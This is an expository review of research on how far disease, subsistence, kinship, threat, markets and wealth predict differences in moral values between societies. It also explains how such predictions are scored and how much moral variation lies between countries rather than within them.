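# How much human moral variation ecological and economic conditions predict

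## What is being predicted, from what, and how prediction is scored

Moral values differ between societies, and researchers in anthropology, psychology and economics have long tried to explain the differences by living conditions such as disease, how people get their food, how far their family ties extend, the dangers they face and their wealth. For example, societies differ in how much intent matters when people judge a wrong. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told 322 people in ten societies short stories of wrongdoing and varied whether the wrongdoer had meant it. Listeners in Los Angeles and in a rural Ukrainian community judged intended wrongs much more harshly than unintended ones. Intent made no significant overall difference on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among Himba herders in Namibia.

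Barrett and colleagues did not set out to explain this pattern. Suppose someone knew only the living conditions of an eleventh society and tried to predict whether people there excuse accidents, and what the rest of their morality is like. How well she would do depends heavily on what she counts as morality and as a condition, and on how she scores her predictions.

### What counts as a moral value

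Much of the research uses a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where people who prize one value tend to prize its neighbours and opposite values conflict, so two dimensions summarise all ten. One runs from openness to change (independent thought and action) to conservation (order, self-restriction, keeping things as they were). The other runs from self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) to self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others).

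Much of Schwartz's circle of values has little to do with morality. Someone can value excitement or wealth without blaming others who don't. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What kinds of value motives guide people in their moral attitudes?*, distinguish personal values from prescriptive values, which people in a society expect everyone to hold. Respect for tradition, for example, can be either. The researchers had 1,456 students in eight countries rate Schwartz's values both for personal importance and for how far society expected them. In countries where students leaned towards openness on either rating, they were also more lenient about personal and sexual matters, such as divorce and abortion. So one dimension of the circle is related to moral judgement, though it doesn't measure it directly.

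Two countries could also score the same on universalism and still disagree about whether it covers immigrants. *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* (2007) used representative samples from 21 countries and found that, where moral inclusiveness is high, people take universalism to cover all members of society.

Moral foundations come closer to morality proper. The theory holds that people everywhere have a handful of basic moral intuitions, to which cultures give different weight. In the current version, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, there are six:

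- care, about not hurting others;
- equality, about equal treatment and equal outcomes;
- proportionality, about rewards that match merit or contribution;
- loyalty, about cooperating with one's own group against others;
- authority, about deference to legitimate leaders and defence of traditions;
- purity, about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Respondents read 36 statements, for instance that chastity is an important virtue, and mark on a five-point scale how well each describes them. Researchers often group loyalty, authority and purity as binding moral concerns because they hold groups together. This grouping fits the United States better than most places. Atari and colleagues examined which concerns go together in 19 other nations and found two separate clusters only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Peru, one of the clusters paired purity with equality.

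Purity scores are also hard to compare between countries. A comparison is valid only if people with the same underlying level of concern answer each item the same way wherever they live. Atari and colleagues checked this item by item and, by convention, allowed up to 25 percent of the checks to fail. Loyalty barely passed. Purity failed almost 40 percent of one kind of check, so a nation's purity score partly reflects how people there read the questions. This complicates the finding that purity rose more steeply than any other concern with a nation's cultural distance from the United States.

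Individualism and collectivism describe how much weight people give to personal choice relative to loyalty and duty to their group. The contrast overlaps with Schwartz's openness and conservation, and it also covers many non-moral matters, such as how people choose a job.

Tightness is how strict a society's norms are, whatever those norms are, so a high score doesn't show whether people care more about fairness or chastity. *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (2011), a study of 33 nations by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues, describes tight cultures as having many strong norms and little tolerance of deviance, and loose cultures as having weak norms and a lot of tolerance. In part of the questioning, described by Catt (2011) in *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*, the 6,823 participants rated how appropriate behaviours such as kissing, singing,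 arguing, eating and swearing are in 15 settings, including a bank, a funeral, a lift and a bedroom. Societies where people rule out more behaviours in ordinary settings count as tighter.

Economic games record what people do with real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum with a stranger, who can accept or refuse. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. The size of the offer roughly measures the proposer's fairness or fear of refusal, and refusals measure willingness to give up money to punish unfairness. Other games give players a chance to cheat unseen.

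Moral foundations and judgements of stories measure morality itself, and games measure behaviour that morality governs. Schwartz's values, individualism and tightness describe culture more broadly. This distinction matters when interpreting the best-known overall figure. *How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (Wormley, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) attributes 16 to 20 percent of cultural variation to nine ecological conditions, but this is an average over 66 outcomes that include personality traits.

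### What counts as a condition

The conditions that come up most often in this research are these.

| Condition | How researchers usually score it |
|---|---|
| Pathogen load | Share of all deaths that come from infectious disease; for earlier periods, ratings from old medical maps and records |
| Subsistence mode | Share of a society's food that comes from gathering, hunting, fishing, herding and farming; sometimes the main crop, such as rice or wheat |
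| Kinship intensity | An index of customs such as cousin marriage, extended-family households, polygyny and descent through one parent's line |
| Threat | Deaths from accidents and violence per 100,000 people; histories of war, disaster, scarcity or epidemic |
| Market integration | Share of a household's food that it buys instead of producing |
| Wealth | Gross domestic product (GDP) per person |

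*The Ecology-Culture Dataset* (Wormley, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) is a convenient source of such scores and covers 220 countries. Its nine conditions are rainfall, temperature, GDP per person, income inequality, deaths from external causes, life expectancy, disease threat, population density and unemployment. Wormley and colleagues defend this broad definition of ecology by arguing that an animal's environment includes the other members of its species and the resources it can obtain.

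Each condition can also be scored in many ways. A country's disease threat could be this year's level, the average since records began, the worst year, or the amount of change from year to year. Wormley and colleagues compute eleven such figures for every condition, and the choice affects how closely the conditions match culture. As an illustration, they grouped 43 countries into a tree by their similarity on Schwartz's measures of national culture, built further trees from the nine conditions, and compared them on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no resemblance. Current levels of the conditions gave 0.26, variability over time gave 0.30, and one measure of their unpredictability gave −0.04, or almost no resemblance. Brazil and the United States are close in both culture and current conditions, but South Korea and Spain fall into different cultural clusters despite having very similar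 conditions.

*Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) defines kinship intensity as how central kinship is to people's identity and relationships, and describes it as a network. Where kinship is intensive, any two people who deal with each other also share many relatives and allies. Cousin marriage and marriage within the group add to these shared ties. Where kinship is extensive, as among many mobile foragers, people marry outside the group and keep up ties with unrelated people far away, who can help when the local food supply fails. Western societies reached low kinship intensity in a different way, through small nuclear families and weak ties to other kin.

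Moral beliefs don't affect rainfall, but cousin marriage is a social institution, and a rule about who may marry whom is already a moral rule, or very close to one. Curtin and colleagues similarly treat institutions as packages of social norms, and argue that norms and minds shape each other over time. Some of the scholars they cite trace intensive kinship to farming and fixed fishing grounds, where families needed many people to defend a place. Others point to a very different kind of cause, crediting the medieval Church with breaking up large kin groups in Western Europe. If kinship intensity predicts how people judge accidents, then one set of norms is to some extent predicting another, and what produced the first set is still an open question.

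Markets raise the same difficulty, since they depend on rules about trust and fair dealing. So does wealth, because thrift or trust may help make a country rich. Even the share of deaths from infection depends on what a government spends on clean water and clinics. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* reports that Schwartz correlated his country-level values with household size, national income per head and an index of democracy. Few people would call democracy an ecological condition, and a strong correlation between it and egalitarian values would be no surprise.

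### How to score the guess

Prediction is usually scored by the variance explained, or R², which is calculated here from the correlation, r. The correlation measures how closely two quantities move together in a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose that pathogen load and average loyalty scores correlate at r = 0.5 across a set of countries. R² is then 0.5² = 0.25, so pathogen load accounts for 25 percent of the variance in loyalty scores between those countries.

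The share of variation between countries that pathogen load "accounts for" is the proportion by which it reduces the total squared error of prediction. The first total comes from guessing the overall average for every country, which is the best guess without knowing anything about them. The second comes from guessing each country's value from its pathogen load, using the straight line that fits best.

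R² = 1 − (squared errors with the predictor ÷ squared errors without it)

With several predictors, R² is defined the same way, and the guesses come from the best combination of those predictors. An R² of 25 percent makes the typical error only about 13 percent smaller than it would be if every guess were the average, because the error shrinks with the square root of the unexplained share of the variance (the square root of 0.75 is about 0.87). If disease and loyalty scores both follow a bell curve and two of the countries are drawn at random, the one with more disease will also have the higher loyalty score two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

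All of this concerns differences between countries, not between individuals. In the data of Atari and colleagues, the average loyalty score is 4.11 in Nigeria and 3.22 in New Zealand, a large gap for a five-point scale. But the standard deviation within New Zealand, roughly how far a typical person is from the national average, is 1.00. If scores follow a bell curve, nearly one in five New Zealanders would score above the average Nigerian. Political divisions account for some of the variation within a country. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* warns against treating a country as a culture, and points out that conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than leftists do.

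If country averages account for a tenth of the differences among individuals, and a condition explains a quarter of the differences between countries, then it explains a quarter of a tenth, or 2.5 percent, of the differences among individuals. This makes it a little misleading to compare country figures with the results of ordinary psychology, as Wormley's team did in The Conversation when they set their nearly 20 percent beside the 4 or 5 percent typical of social psychology. Most studies in that field compare individuals, and averaging by country removes most individual differences.

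A factor that predicts moral differences between countries can fail to predict differences between individuals. In the student survey by Vauclair and colleagues, moral attitudes were predicted by the country's average perception of what society expected, but not by a student's own perception. Moral judgement also varies with the situation. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that the use of intent varies more between contexts within each society than it does between societies. American law, for example, ignores intent when someone's wild animal injures a neighbour. They suspect the same is true of individualism, since a person may be collectivist at home and individualist at work.

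A good predictor need not be a cause. *Parasites and politics* re-examined the evidence that parasites make societies more traditional, religious and collectivist. The number of bird and mammal species in a country explained its traditionalism significantly better than parasite load did, and latitude explained religiosity and collectivism better than any count of species. Bird and mammal diversity presumably doesn't make people traditionalist. Places near the equator have more species of most things and also differ from cooler places in income, history and much else, so one of these features can easily stand in for another. Species counts can therefore help predict values in an unfamiliar country, but a health ministry couldn't use them to work out whether eliminating malaria would change people's values.

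Finally, a formula can fit the countries it was built on and fail on others, partly because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the cases used for fitting, even if the predictor is pure noise. Nine columns of random numbers, fitted to 33 nations, would on average "explain" 9/32 of the variation between them, or 28 percent. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors, but testing the formula on cases held back from the fitting is a more convincing check. To measure how predictable each condition had been over the years, Wormley and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to 80 percent of a country's record and scored it on the other 20 percent. For moral values, researchers can hold back countries instead of years. On the held-back cases, a useless formula scores around zero, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below zero.

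The choice of which countries to hold back affects how well a prediction scores. Wormley and colleagues caution that neighbouring countries are not independent cases, because they share ancestors and borrow from one another. Someone with data on Germany can make a decent guess about Austria without knowing anything about its diseases, crops or marriages.

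## Why living conditions might shape moral values

A correlation between a living condition and a value is more likely to hold in a country that hasn't been studied if a causal mechanism links the two. Researchers have proposed five main mechanisms. Living conditions tend to occur together (poor countries often have more disease, more danger and weaker public services), so the best test of each mechanism is a prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

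### Disease and danger

Parasite-stress theory starts from the claim that immune defences work best against local strains of parasites. Fincher and Thornhill argue in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality* (2012) that this is because parasites and the people they infect evolve against each other locally. The human parasite *Leishmania braziliensis*, for example, has at least 124 distinct strains across Peru and Bolivia. A stranger may therefore carry an infection that local people can't fight off. Strangers also don't know the local customs for preparing food and keeping clean, some of which prevent disease.

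Where infection is common, people benefit from staying near home, avoiding outsiders, enforcing local customs and standing by the relatives and neighbours who will care for them when they are sick. Where infection is rare, the same habits do more harm than good, because outsiders also bring trade, new ideas and marriage partners. Fincher and Thornhill propose that people have evolved to adjust to the local level of disease, becoming more loyal to their group and warier of outsiders as it rises. *Greater traditionalism predicts COVID-19 precautionary behaviors across 27 societies* focuses on the idea that following tradition may itself protect people from disease. This could be true even if the claim about outsiders is false.

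Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, point out that this theory is distinctive in claiming that the response is specific to infection. If people favour their own group just as much under famine or war, and disease predicts nothing further once those are accounted for, there is no need to suppose a special defence against parasites. The theory also predicts that people in countries with more disease will be more easily disgusted, which *Why do people vary in disgust?* singles out for testing.

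In the theory of threat and tightness, disease is a danger like war, disaster and scarcity. Danger makes coordination more valuable, and strict norms help people coordinate. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) reviews an early example from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's work on the Trobriand Islands. The islanders had relaxed norms for fishing in the lagoon, which was easy, but strictly observed magical practices for fishing on the open sea, which was dangerous.

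Roos, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, worked out the logic in a computer simulation. In one version, simulated people (agents) play a game like meeting another car on a narrow road: keeping left or keeping right works equally well, as long as both drivers do the same. Agents can also pay to punish others. Agents with higher fitness spread their behaviour more, and fitness rises with total payoff, but by less and less:

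fitness = 1 − e^(−0.1 × payoff)

Every agent has a basic income of 30, and a threat reduces it. Four games with well-coordinated partners add 8, while four games with partners who act at random add 4 on average. If the threat takes 10, the totals are 28 and 24, and fitness is 0.94 or 0.91, so coordination hardly matters. If the threat takes 32, the totals are 6 and 2, and fitness is 0.45 or 0.18, so coordination makes an agent about two and a half times as likely to pass on its behaviour. Punishing deviance also spreads, because agents who do it keep their neighbours coordinated.

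In these simulations, danger produces a strict norm, but whether everyone keeps left or right is a matter of chance. Threat should therefore be a much better predictor of how strict a society is than of what it is strict about. In a second version, where agents can contribute to a common pool or freeload, norms tighten quickly when a danger appears and relax more slowly after it has gone.

The theory would be hard to defend if countries with long histories of invasion and disaster were no stricter than safer ones. Because the simulation treats a threat as a loss of income, it also makes a riskier prediction, that a poor but peaceful society should be as strict as a rich one in danger.

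### Food, kin and trade

Theories of subsistence make more specific predictions about values. Farmers who grow irrigated rice share water, so they have to agree on when to flood and drain the fields. They also need each other's labour at planting and harvest. A household that ignores its neighbours can ruin their crop. A family can grow wheat on rainfall with much less help. Generations of rice farming should therefore favour duty to the group and strict norms, while wheat farming should favour independence.

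Herders face a different problem because a thief can drive off a family's whole wealth in a night. Where there are no police, the best protection is a reputation for hitting back, which could make retaliation a moral duty. In the models that Gelfand and colleagues review, norms of retaliation are consistently more likely to emerge where the state is absent. Herding also takes husbands away for long periods, and the economist Anke Becker traces norms that restrict women's sexuality to their absence. Herding may therefore produce these two kinds of norms through separate mechanisms, each of which needs its own evidence.

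The clearest test of a subsistence theory compares neighbours who share a state, a language and a religion but farm differently. If rice and wheat farmers in such a place had the same values, the theory would be much less convincing. Herders who prize retaliation even though effective police protect their animals are harder to interpret, because either the theory is wrong or they inherited the norm from people who needed it.

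Kinship theories explain moral differences by whom people depend on. Where kinship is intensive, relatives provide land, a spouse, protection and support in old age, so much of morality consists of duties to particular people. Giving a job to a cousin is seen as loyalty, and refusing may be seen as wrong. If a man injures someone from another family, his relatives may owe compensation whether or not he meant to do it, so people have less reason to ask about his intent. People without such ties have to deal with others who aren't connected to them through family, so they need rules that apply to everybody and need to judge individuals by their character, for which intent is good evidence.

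The claim that the medieval Church weakened kinship in Western Europe rests on the Western Church's bans on cousin marriage. The Eastern Church did not have the same policies, so comparing the two churches can test the theory. If long exposure to either church were associated with the same impartial values today, Christianity in general would be a better explanation than kinship.

The fifth group of theories concerns markets and material security. According to the market hypothesis that Hruschka and Henrich describe, people who constantly trade with strangers need norms of fair dealing, which they eventually follow for their own sake. Markets also spread more easily where people already have such norms. If this is right, people in market societies should treat strangers fairly even in anonymous games, where they have no punishment to fear. Differences in wealth shouldn't account for the pattern.

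Material security affects how much people need family and friends as insurance. Where courts, hospitals and pensions are unreliable, people depend on family and friends when things go wrong, and favouring them helps secure that support. Better public services should therefore make favouritism less useful even if the amount of disease stays the same, which parasite-stress theory gives no reason to expect.

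It is rarely possible to tell these explanations apart from the history of a single society. Hruschka and Henrich describe the Iban of Borneo, who in the nineteenth century took heads from neighbouring groups but regarded killing one of their own as about as serious as incest. Two centuries later, headhunting has ended and many Iban also think of themselves as Malaysians. Colonial and state law, wage labour, schools, mass media and world religions all arrived in the meantime, so several theories could explain the change.

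### Responding to the present or inheriting the past

All five theories leave open how conditions come to affect people's values. People might respond directly to their surroundings, or learn norms that suited the conditions their ancestors faced. *Evoked and transmitted culture models* calls the first result evoked culture and the second transmitted culture. Its example of evoked culture is family size, which fell from about six children per woman to two in both Iran and Korea as their economies developed, despite their very different religious traditions. Its example of transmitted culture is language, since the best predictor of a person's language is the language of her parents. Most values presumably lie between the two, and Fincher and Thornhill expect people to choose, from the values they are taught, the ones that suit local conditions.

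The routes change moral values at different speeds. A direct response can happen within months. A response that depends on childhood experience takes decades to change a population, because adults have already formed their outlook. Hruschka and Henrich cite research in Georgia and Sierra Leone that found war made people more egalitarian towards their own group, but mostly if they lived through it between the ages of about 7 and 20. Norms passed down over generations can take centuries to change.

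The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether the threat of disease quickly changes moral attitudes. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange (2024), in *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed Dutch adults four times between May 2020 and June 2022, starting with 1,011 people and ending with 537. Average concern about disease fell from 5.00 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, but attitudes to immigrants didn't detectably change. People whose own worry rose or fell didn't shift their attitudes to match. The first survey came after the pandemic had begun, so it could have missed an initial rise in prejudice, but other Dutch research found prejudice no higher in May 2020 than in 2017. These results are evidence against a quick response to disease, though growing up with frequent infections, or inheriting norms from people who did, could still have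 an effect.

If children take their values partly from their parents, values should lag behind changes in living conditions. Suppose each generation takes four fifths of its position on some value from its parents and one fifth from whatever present conditions favour. If conditions change once and then stay the same, the gap between people's values and those the new conditions favour shrinks to 80 percent of its original size after one generation, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. Values therefore remain closer to what the old conditions favoured for three generations, and a researcher who looked only at present conditions would underestimate how much conditions matter.

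The Derung, a farming people in south-western China, are a real case at an early stage. In their upstream villages, households that farm together traditionally share the harvest equally, however many workers each one supplied. The government converted 97 percent of the farmland in Derung town back to forest between 2002 and 2005, a road arrived in 2006, and land and labour became more valuable. In *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) had villagers divide 25 kilograms of rice in a bargaining game. Of the 21 proposers who had supplied twice as much labour as their partner, 12 still offered half.

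Most villagers did not think this was the best arrangement. When asked about the unequal case, 52 of 72 preferred a division by labour, and 51 correctly guessed that most others did too. In interviews about their real partnerships, villagers rarely expected disapproval if they proposed a different split. They said they wanted to follow tradition and do what others did. So far, the norm has lasted only about two decades beyond the conditions that suited it.

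Defenders of any of the five theories can also use lags to explain away a failed prediction. They can attribute it to some earlier condition, and with enough history to choose from, they will probably find one that fits. To make the inherited version of a theory testable, they have to name the past condition in advance. If that version is right, values should also be drifting towards what present conditions favour.

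Lags should be longer where the climate changes little from one generation to the next, because customs that suited people's grandparents are still useful there. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, whose work Gelfand and colleagues summarise, compared climate records from the years 500 to 1900 and found stronger attachment to tradition in societies whose climate had varied less between generations.

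In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) created a stable and a variable world in an online experiment. They divided 1,093 people among 12 "cultures", each with six generations of about 15 people. Participants played a fishing game in which each bait caught one kind of fish 90 percent of the time and another kind the rest of the time. One fish was worth more, but the prices shown didn't help participants choose a bait. They therefore had to rely on a message from someone in the previous generation, which they could edit before passing it on.

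The first messages recommended either the best bait or the best fish. In the stable cultures, each bait always caught the same fish, while in the variable ones, the fish that each bait caught were swapped every generation. The value of each fish never changed. The more often people chose the right bait, the more likely their messages were to reach the next generation. Participants didn't know about this selection or the swaps.

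By the last generation, 95.5 percent of messages in the stable cultures mentioned bait and only 23.6 percent mentioned fish. People in these cultures mostly learned what to do. In the variable cultures, 78.7 percent of messages mentioned fish, so people there more often learned what to aim for and could work out the bait themselves. Participants didn't know that their world varied, so selection among messages explains the difference better than foresight does.

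Roberts-Gaal and colleagues predicted that bait would gradually disappear from the messages in the variable cultures, but 79.8 percent of the final messages there still mentioned it. Most of these explained which bait caught which fish, but that information was out of date by the time the reader fished. Bait choices improved over the generations in the stable cultures but not detectably in the variable ones.

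The result concerns fishing advice and comes from only six small cultures in each condition. It may still apply to morality, because moral teaching also contains both procedures ("don't eat pork") and aims ("don't harm others"). If it does, societies with a stable past should hand down more fixed rules, and those rules should lag further behind when conditions change.

### Norms with no condition behind them

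Values that lag behind changed conditions eventually catch up, but some differences between societies may never disappear, because no difference in conditions produced them. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) compares two mathematical models of how groups could stay different.

In the first model, people tend to copy the majority and successful individuals, and everyone shares a mild inborn bias towards some value of the behaviour. Each group ends up at a weighted average:

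final value = (a × best value for the environment + b × value favoured by the bias) ÷ (a + b)

The weight *a* is larger when learners observe more people and when payoffs drop more steeply with distance from the best value. The weight *b* is the strength of the bias. The group's starting point doesn't appear in the formula, so two groups in the same environment end up the same, whatever their histories. Once groups have settled, a researcher who knew their environments and the bias could predict every difference between them, so R² would be 100 percent.

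The second model removes all differences in environment and adds norm reinforcement, meaning that people who follow their group's norms do better than those who don't. Punishment is one cause. Among the Turkana of East Africa, for instance, age-mates beat men who avoid dangerous cattle raids. Rewards have the same effect, as does the greater ease of dealing with people who share one's ways. In the model, individuals do best when their behaviour is typical of their own group and distinguishes them from other groups.

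The groups now push each other apart while the shared bias pulls them together. Unless the bias is very strong, they settle at different values and stay there indefinitely. In one run with two groups, one group crossed the value that the bias favoured and settled on the other side. Where each group ends up depends on where all the groups started, and living conditions explain none of the variation.

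It is uncertain how far this applies to morality. Manning and colleagues modelled only markers of group membership, such as dress and accent. They expect norms with a practical purpose to have the same outcome as in the first model. They expect every group to drift to the shared bias on norms that neither serve a purpose nor mark a group. Food taboos, modest dress and rituals of purification are visible and set people apart, so they are more likely than rules about theft to differ arbitrarily between groups. The Derung also show that a norm can survive without punishment, but in the simulations in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, cooperation is less stable when it rests on conformity alone than when it is backed by punishment.

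The model gives no figure for R², but it does imply a ceiling. If arbitrary differences are unrelated to conditions, then

highest possible R² = variance due to conditions ÷ (variance due to conditions + arbitrary variance)

If half of the variance between societies in some value is arbitrary, even perfect records of every society's diseases, crops, wars and marriages, past and present, would explain only the other half. When values lag behind changing conditions, present conditions alone also give a lower R², but adding historical conditions should raise it. Historical conditions don't help predict arbitrary differences, though the beliefs of a society's ancestors or neighbours might.

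Other models suggest that living conditions could predict more of the variation. Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, modelled norms that vary by degree, such as how much to contribute to a common project. Pressure to match other people did not keep populations' norms different, and even weak environmental pressures or moral preferences determined where those norms settled. Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, likewise find that a weak preference can determine where a culture ends up if it always pushes in the same direction. Many moral norms vary by degree. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, observe that even duelling and footbinding were rarely all-or-nothing.

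These results conflict less with norm reinforcement than they seem to, because Manning and colleagues agree that matching others isn't enough to keep groups distinct. In their account, groups stay distinct because people also benefit from being recognisably different from their neighbours. The explanation therefore depends largely on how often moral rules mark group membership, and also on how people conform. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) found that a model in which people copy common clusters of opinion often fits human decisions better than one in which they copy the average. When opinion is split between two extremes, copying the average would pull everyone to the middle, but copying clusters can preserve the split.

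Living conditions should therefore predict some aspects of morality better than others. They have the best chance of predicting how strict a society is, or how it handles practical problems such as theft and shared water. They should be worst at predicting which foods, clothes and rituals a society treats as sacred.

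## Surveys of individuals: how much moral variation lies between countries

Theories about disease, farming or kinship concern whole societies, but individuals answer questionnaires, and people in the same country often disagree about morality. Surveys of many countries show how much of the moral variation lies between countries and how much lies within them.

### Splitting the variation

Suppose that three people in each of three countries rate the importance of loyalty from 0 to 10.

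| Country | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |
| C | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |

The overall average is 5. Guessing 5 for all nine people gives squared errors that add up to 30. Guessing each person's country average (4, 5 or 6) instead lowers the total to 24. This reduction of 6 is 20 percent of the original 30, so 20 percent of the variation lies between countries. The other 80 percent lies between people in the same country.

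Researchers usually make this split with a multilevel model, which treats each person's score as a sum of three parts:

score = overall average + the country's deviation from it + the person's deviation from the country's average

The model estimates how much each kind of deviation varies, and the between-country share (also called the intraclass correlation) follows directly:

between-country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

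The model also allows for chance. Averages of only three people would differ somewhat even if the three populations were identical, so the model would attribute some of the difference between the averages in the table to chance. With hundreds of people in each of dozens of countries, this adjustment changes the results little.

The share of moral variation that lies between countries limits how much national conditions can predict. GDP per person is the same for everyone in a country, so a formula based on it gives them all the same prediction and can't do better than a formula based on which country each person lives in. The limit doesn't apply to conditions that vary within countries, such as household income.

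### What the surveys found

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets, each with a different measure of values. The first came from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two came from representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Across all three, they found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as important.

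If a culture is a set of shared values, people from the same country should agree with each other and differ from people from other countries. Only conformity values seemed likely to fit this pattern. Conformity means obeying rules and restraining oneself, so it is one of the values closest to tightness, which should vary with living conditions according to the theory of threat.

Fischer and Schwartz also considered two ways questionnaires could hide or create national differences, but neither explained the results. People may compare themselves with those around them, so that an obedient person in a very obedient country rates herself as average. People in some countries may also prefer the high end of any scale.

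Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, gave students around the world 281 questionnaire items and analysed the answers from 30 countries. On average, country accounted for 8 percent of the variance in items about Schwartz's values, which they describe as in line with Fischer and Schwartz's estimates. It accounted for 12 percent in items about moral foundations and 7 percent in items about personality, where they had expected little difference between populations.

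*Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2023) uses answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries on four measures that are closer to morality than most of Schwartz's values. Moral identity is how central being moral is to a person's view of herself. Morality-as-cooperation is how much weight she gives to seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours. The moral circle is the range of people and other beings she thinks deserve moral concern. For prosocial intentions, respondents imagined receiving their country's median daily income and chose how much to give to charity.

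| Measure | Between-country share, all 67 countries | Between-country share, 28 countries with samples representative by age and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Moral identity | 12.3% | 8% |
| Prosocial intentions | 10.7% | 11% |
| Morality-as-cooperation | 9.6% | 7% |
| Moral circle | 4.4% | 4% |

These are shares of the variance left after controlling for age, gender, income inequality and people's own sense of their social position. The raw shares could differ, but not by much, because those four predictors together explain only 0.8 to 4 percent of the variance.

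Even the largest share is small in practical terms. On the moral identity scale, country averages have a standard deviation of about 5 points, while individuals vary around their own country's average with a standard deviation of about 13. If both follow bell curves, two people chosen at random will differ by 15 points on average if they come from the same country and by 16 if they come from different countries.

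### Whether the surveys understate national differences

By contrast, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel wrote in 2010 that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies" (quoted in Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*). On their map of countries by values, an ellipse showing the average standard deviation within countries covers a tiny fraction of the area over which the countries are spread.

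Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at the range of country averages or the share of variance between countries. A map shows the full range, including the most extreme countries, and compares it with the standard deviation of individuals. Differences in moral identity scores would also look fairly large on such a map. Among 67 countries whose averages follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest should be about 23 points apart, nearly twice the standard deviation of individuals within a country. Country still accounts for only an eighth of the variance, because most countries are near the middle. Someone comparing Nigeria with New Zealand may reasonably care about the range, but the between-country share better indicates how much a person's nationality helps in guessing their values.

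How much countries differ also depends on the questions asked. Inglehart and Welzel's map uses questions about religion, national pride and sexual morality, and countries differ more on these than on Schwartz's values. In the student survey by Saucier and colleagues, country accounted for an average of 34 percent of the variance in items about religious devotion and 23 percent in items about loyalty to one's ethnic nation. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* used data on 243 variables from 147,260 people in 88 countries and found large country differences in religious values, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups. Countries differed less in economic values and in the qualities people want in children.

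The moral foundations items differ in a similar way, which their average does not show. Country accounted for 27 percent of the variance in agreement that men and women have different roles in society, 24 percent in agreement that all children need to learn respect for authority, and 26 percent in judging an action by whether it showed love for one's country. These items measure concerns with authority and loyalty, and no item about harm or fairness was among the 42 with the largest country differences. National conditions therefore have more variation between countries to explain in binding moral concerns, such as authority and loyalty, than in concerns about harm and fairness.

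But "dwarf" is too strong even for the items that differ most between countries. The highest share of variation between countries in the student survey was 39 percent, for how often people pray, meditate or study scripture in private. The other 61 percent was between people in the same country.

Magun and colleagues tested the claim for Schwartz's values in Europe. Magun and Rudnev had earlier found that the averages of European countries differed by much less than two standard deviations of individual scores within countries. In the new analysis, the researchers sorted 61,299 people in 33 countries into types according to their answers to all 21 value questions. They found six types, all of them present in every country but in different proportions. The largest type, with 38 percent of people, had the weakest preferences for some values over others. Nordic and Western European countries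 had a more even mix of types than post-Communist and Mediterranean ones.

Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede defended the concept of national culture with evidence that regions within a country tend to resemble each other more than they resemble regions abroad. Magun and colleagues point out that this analysis used regional averages. Bavaria and Saxony can have very similar averages even if two neighbours in Munich disagree about almost everything.

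National differences might also be hidden in what people mean by a value, since two people who rate benevolence equally highly could have very different acts in mind. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of values. The examples mostly varied more within countries than between them. In a second study, people could reliably match most examples from another country to the right value. These results make it less likely that abstract wording hides large national differences, at least in those three countries, though it could still hide disputes about who is owed universal concern.

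Measurement error is a more serious problem for the low figures. People misread questions, click carelessly or answer differently on a bad day. These errors inflate the differences among compatriots but almost cancel out in a country's average over several hundred people, so they lower the between-country share. Elbæk and colleagues assume that a similar effect occurred in their data, because people answered all the questions in the same kind of questionnaire and their answering habits would add to individual differences. If half of the total variance in moral identity were error, the true between-country share would be about 25 percent instead of 12.3, and differences among compatriots would still account for about three quarters of the variance.

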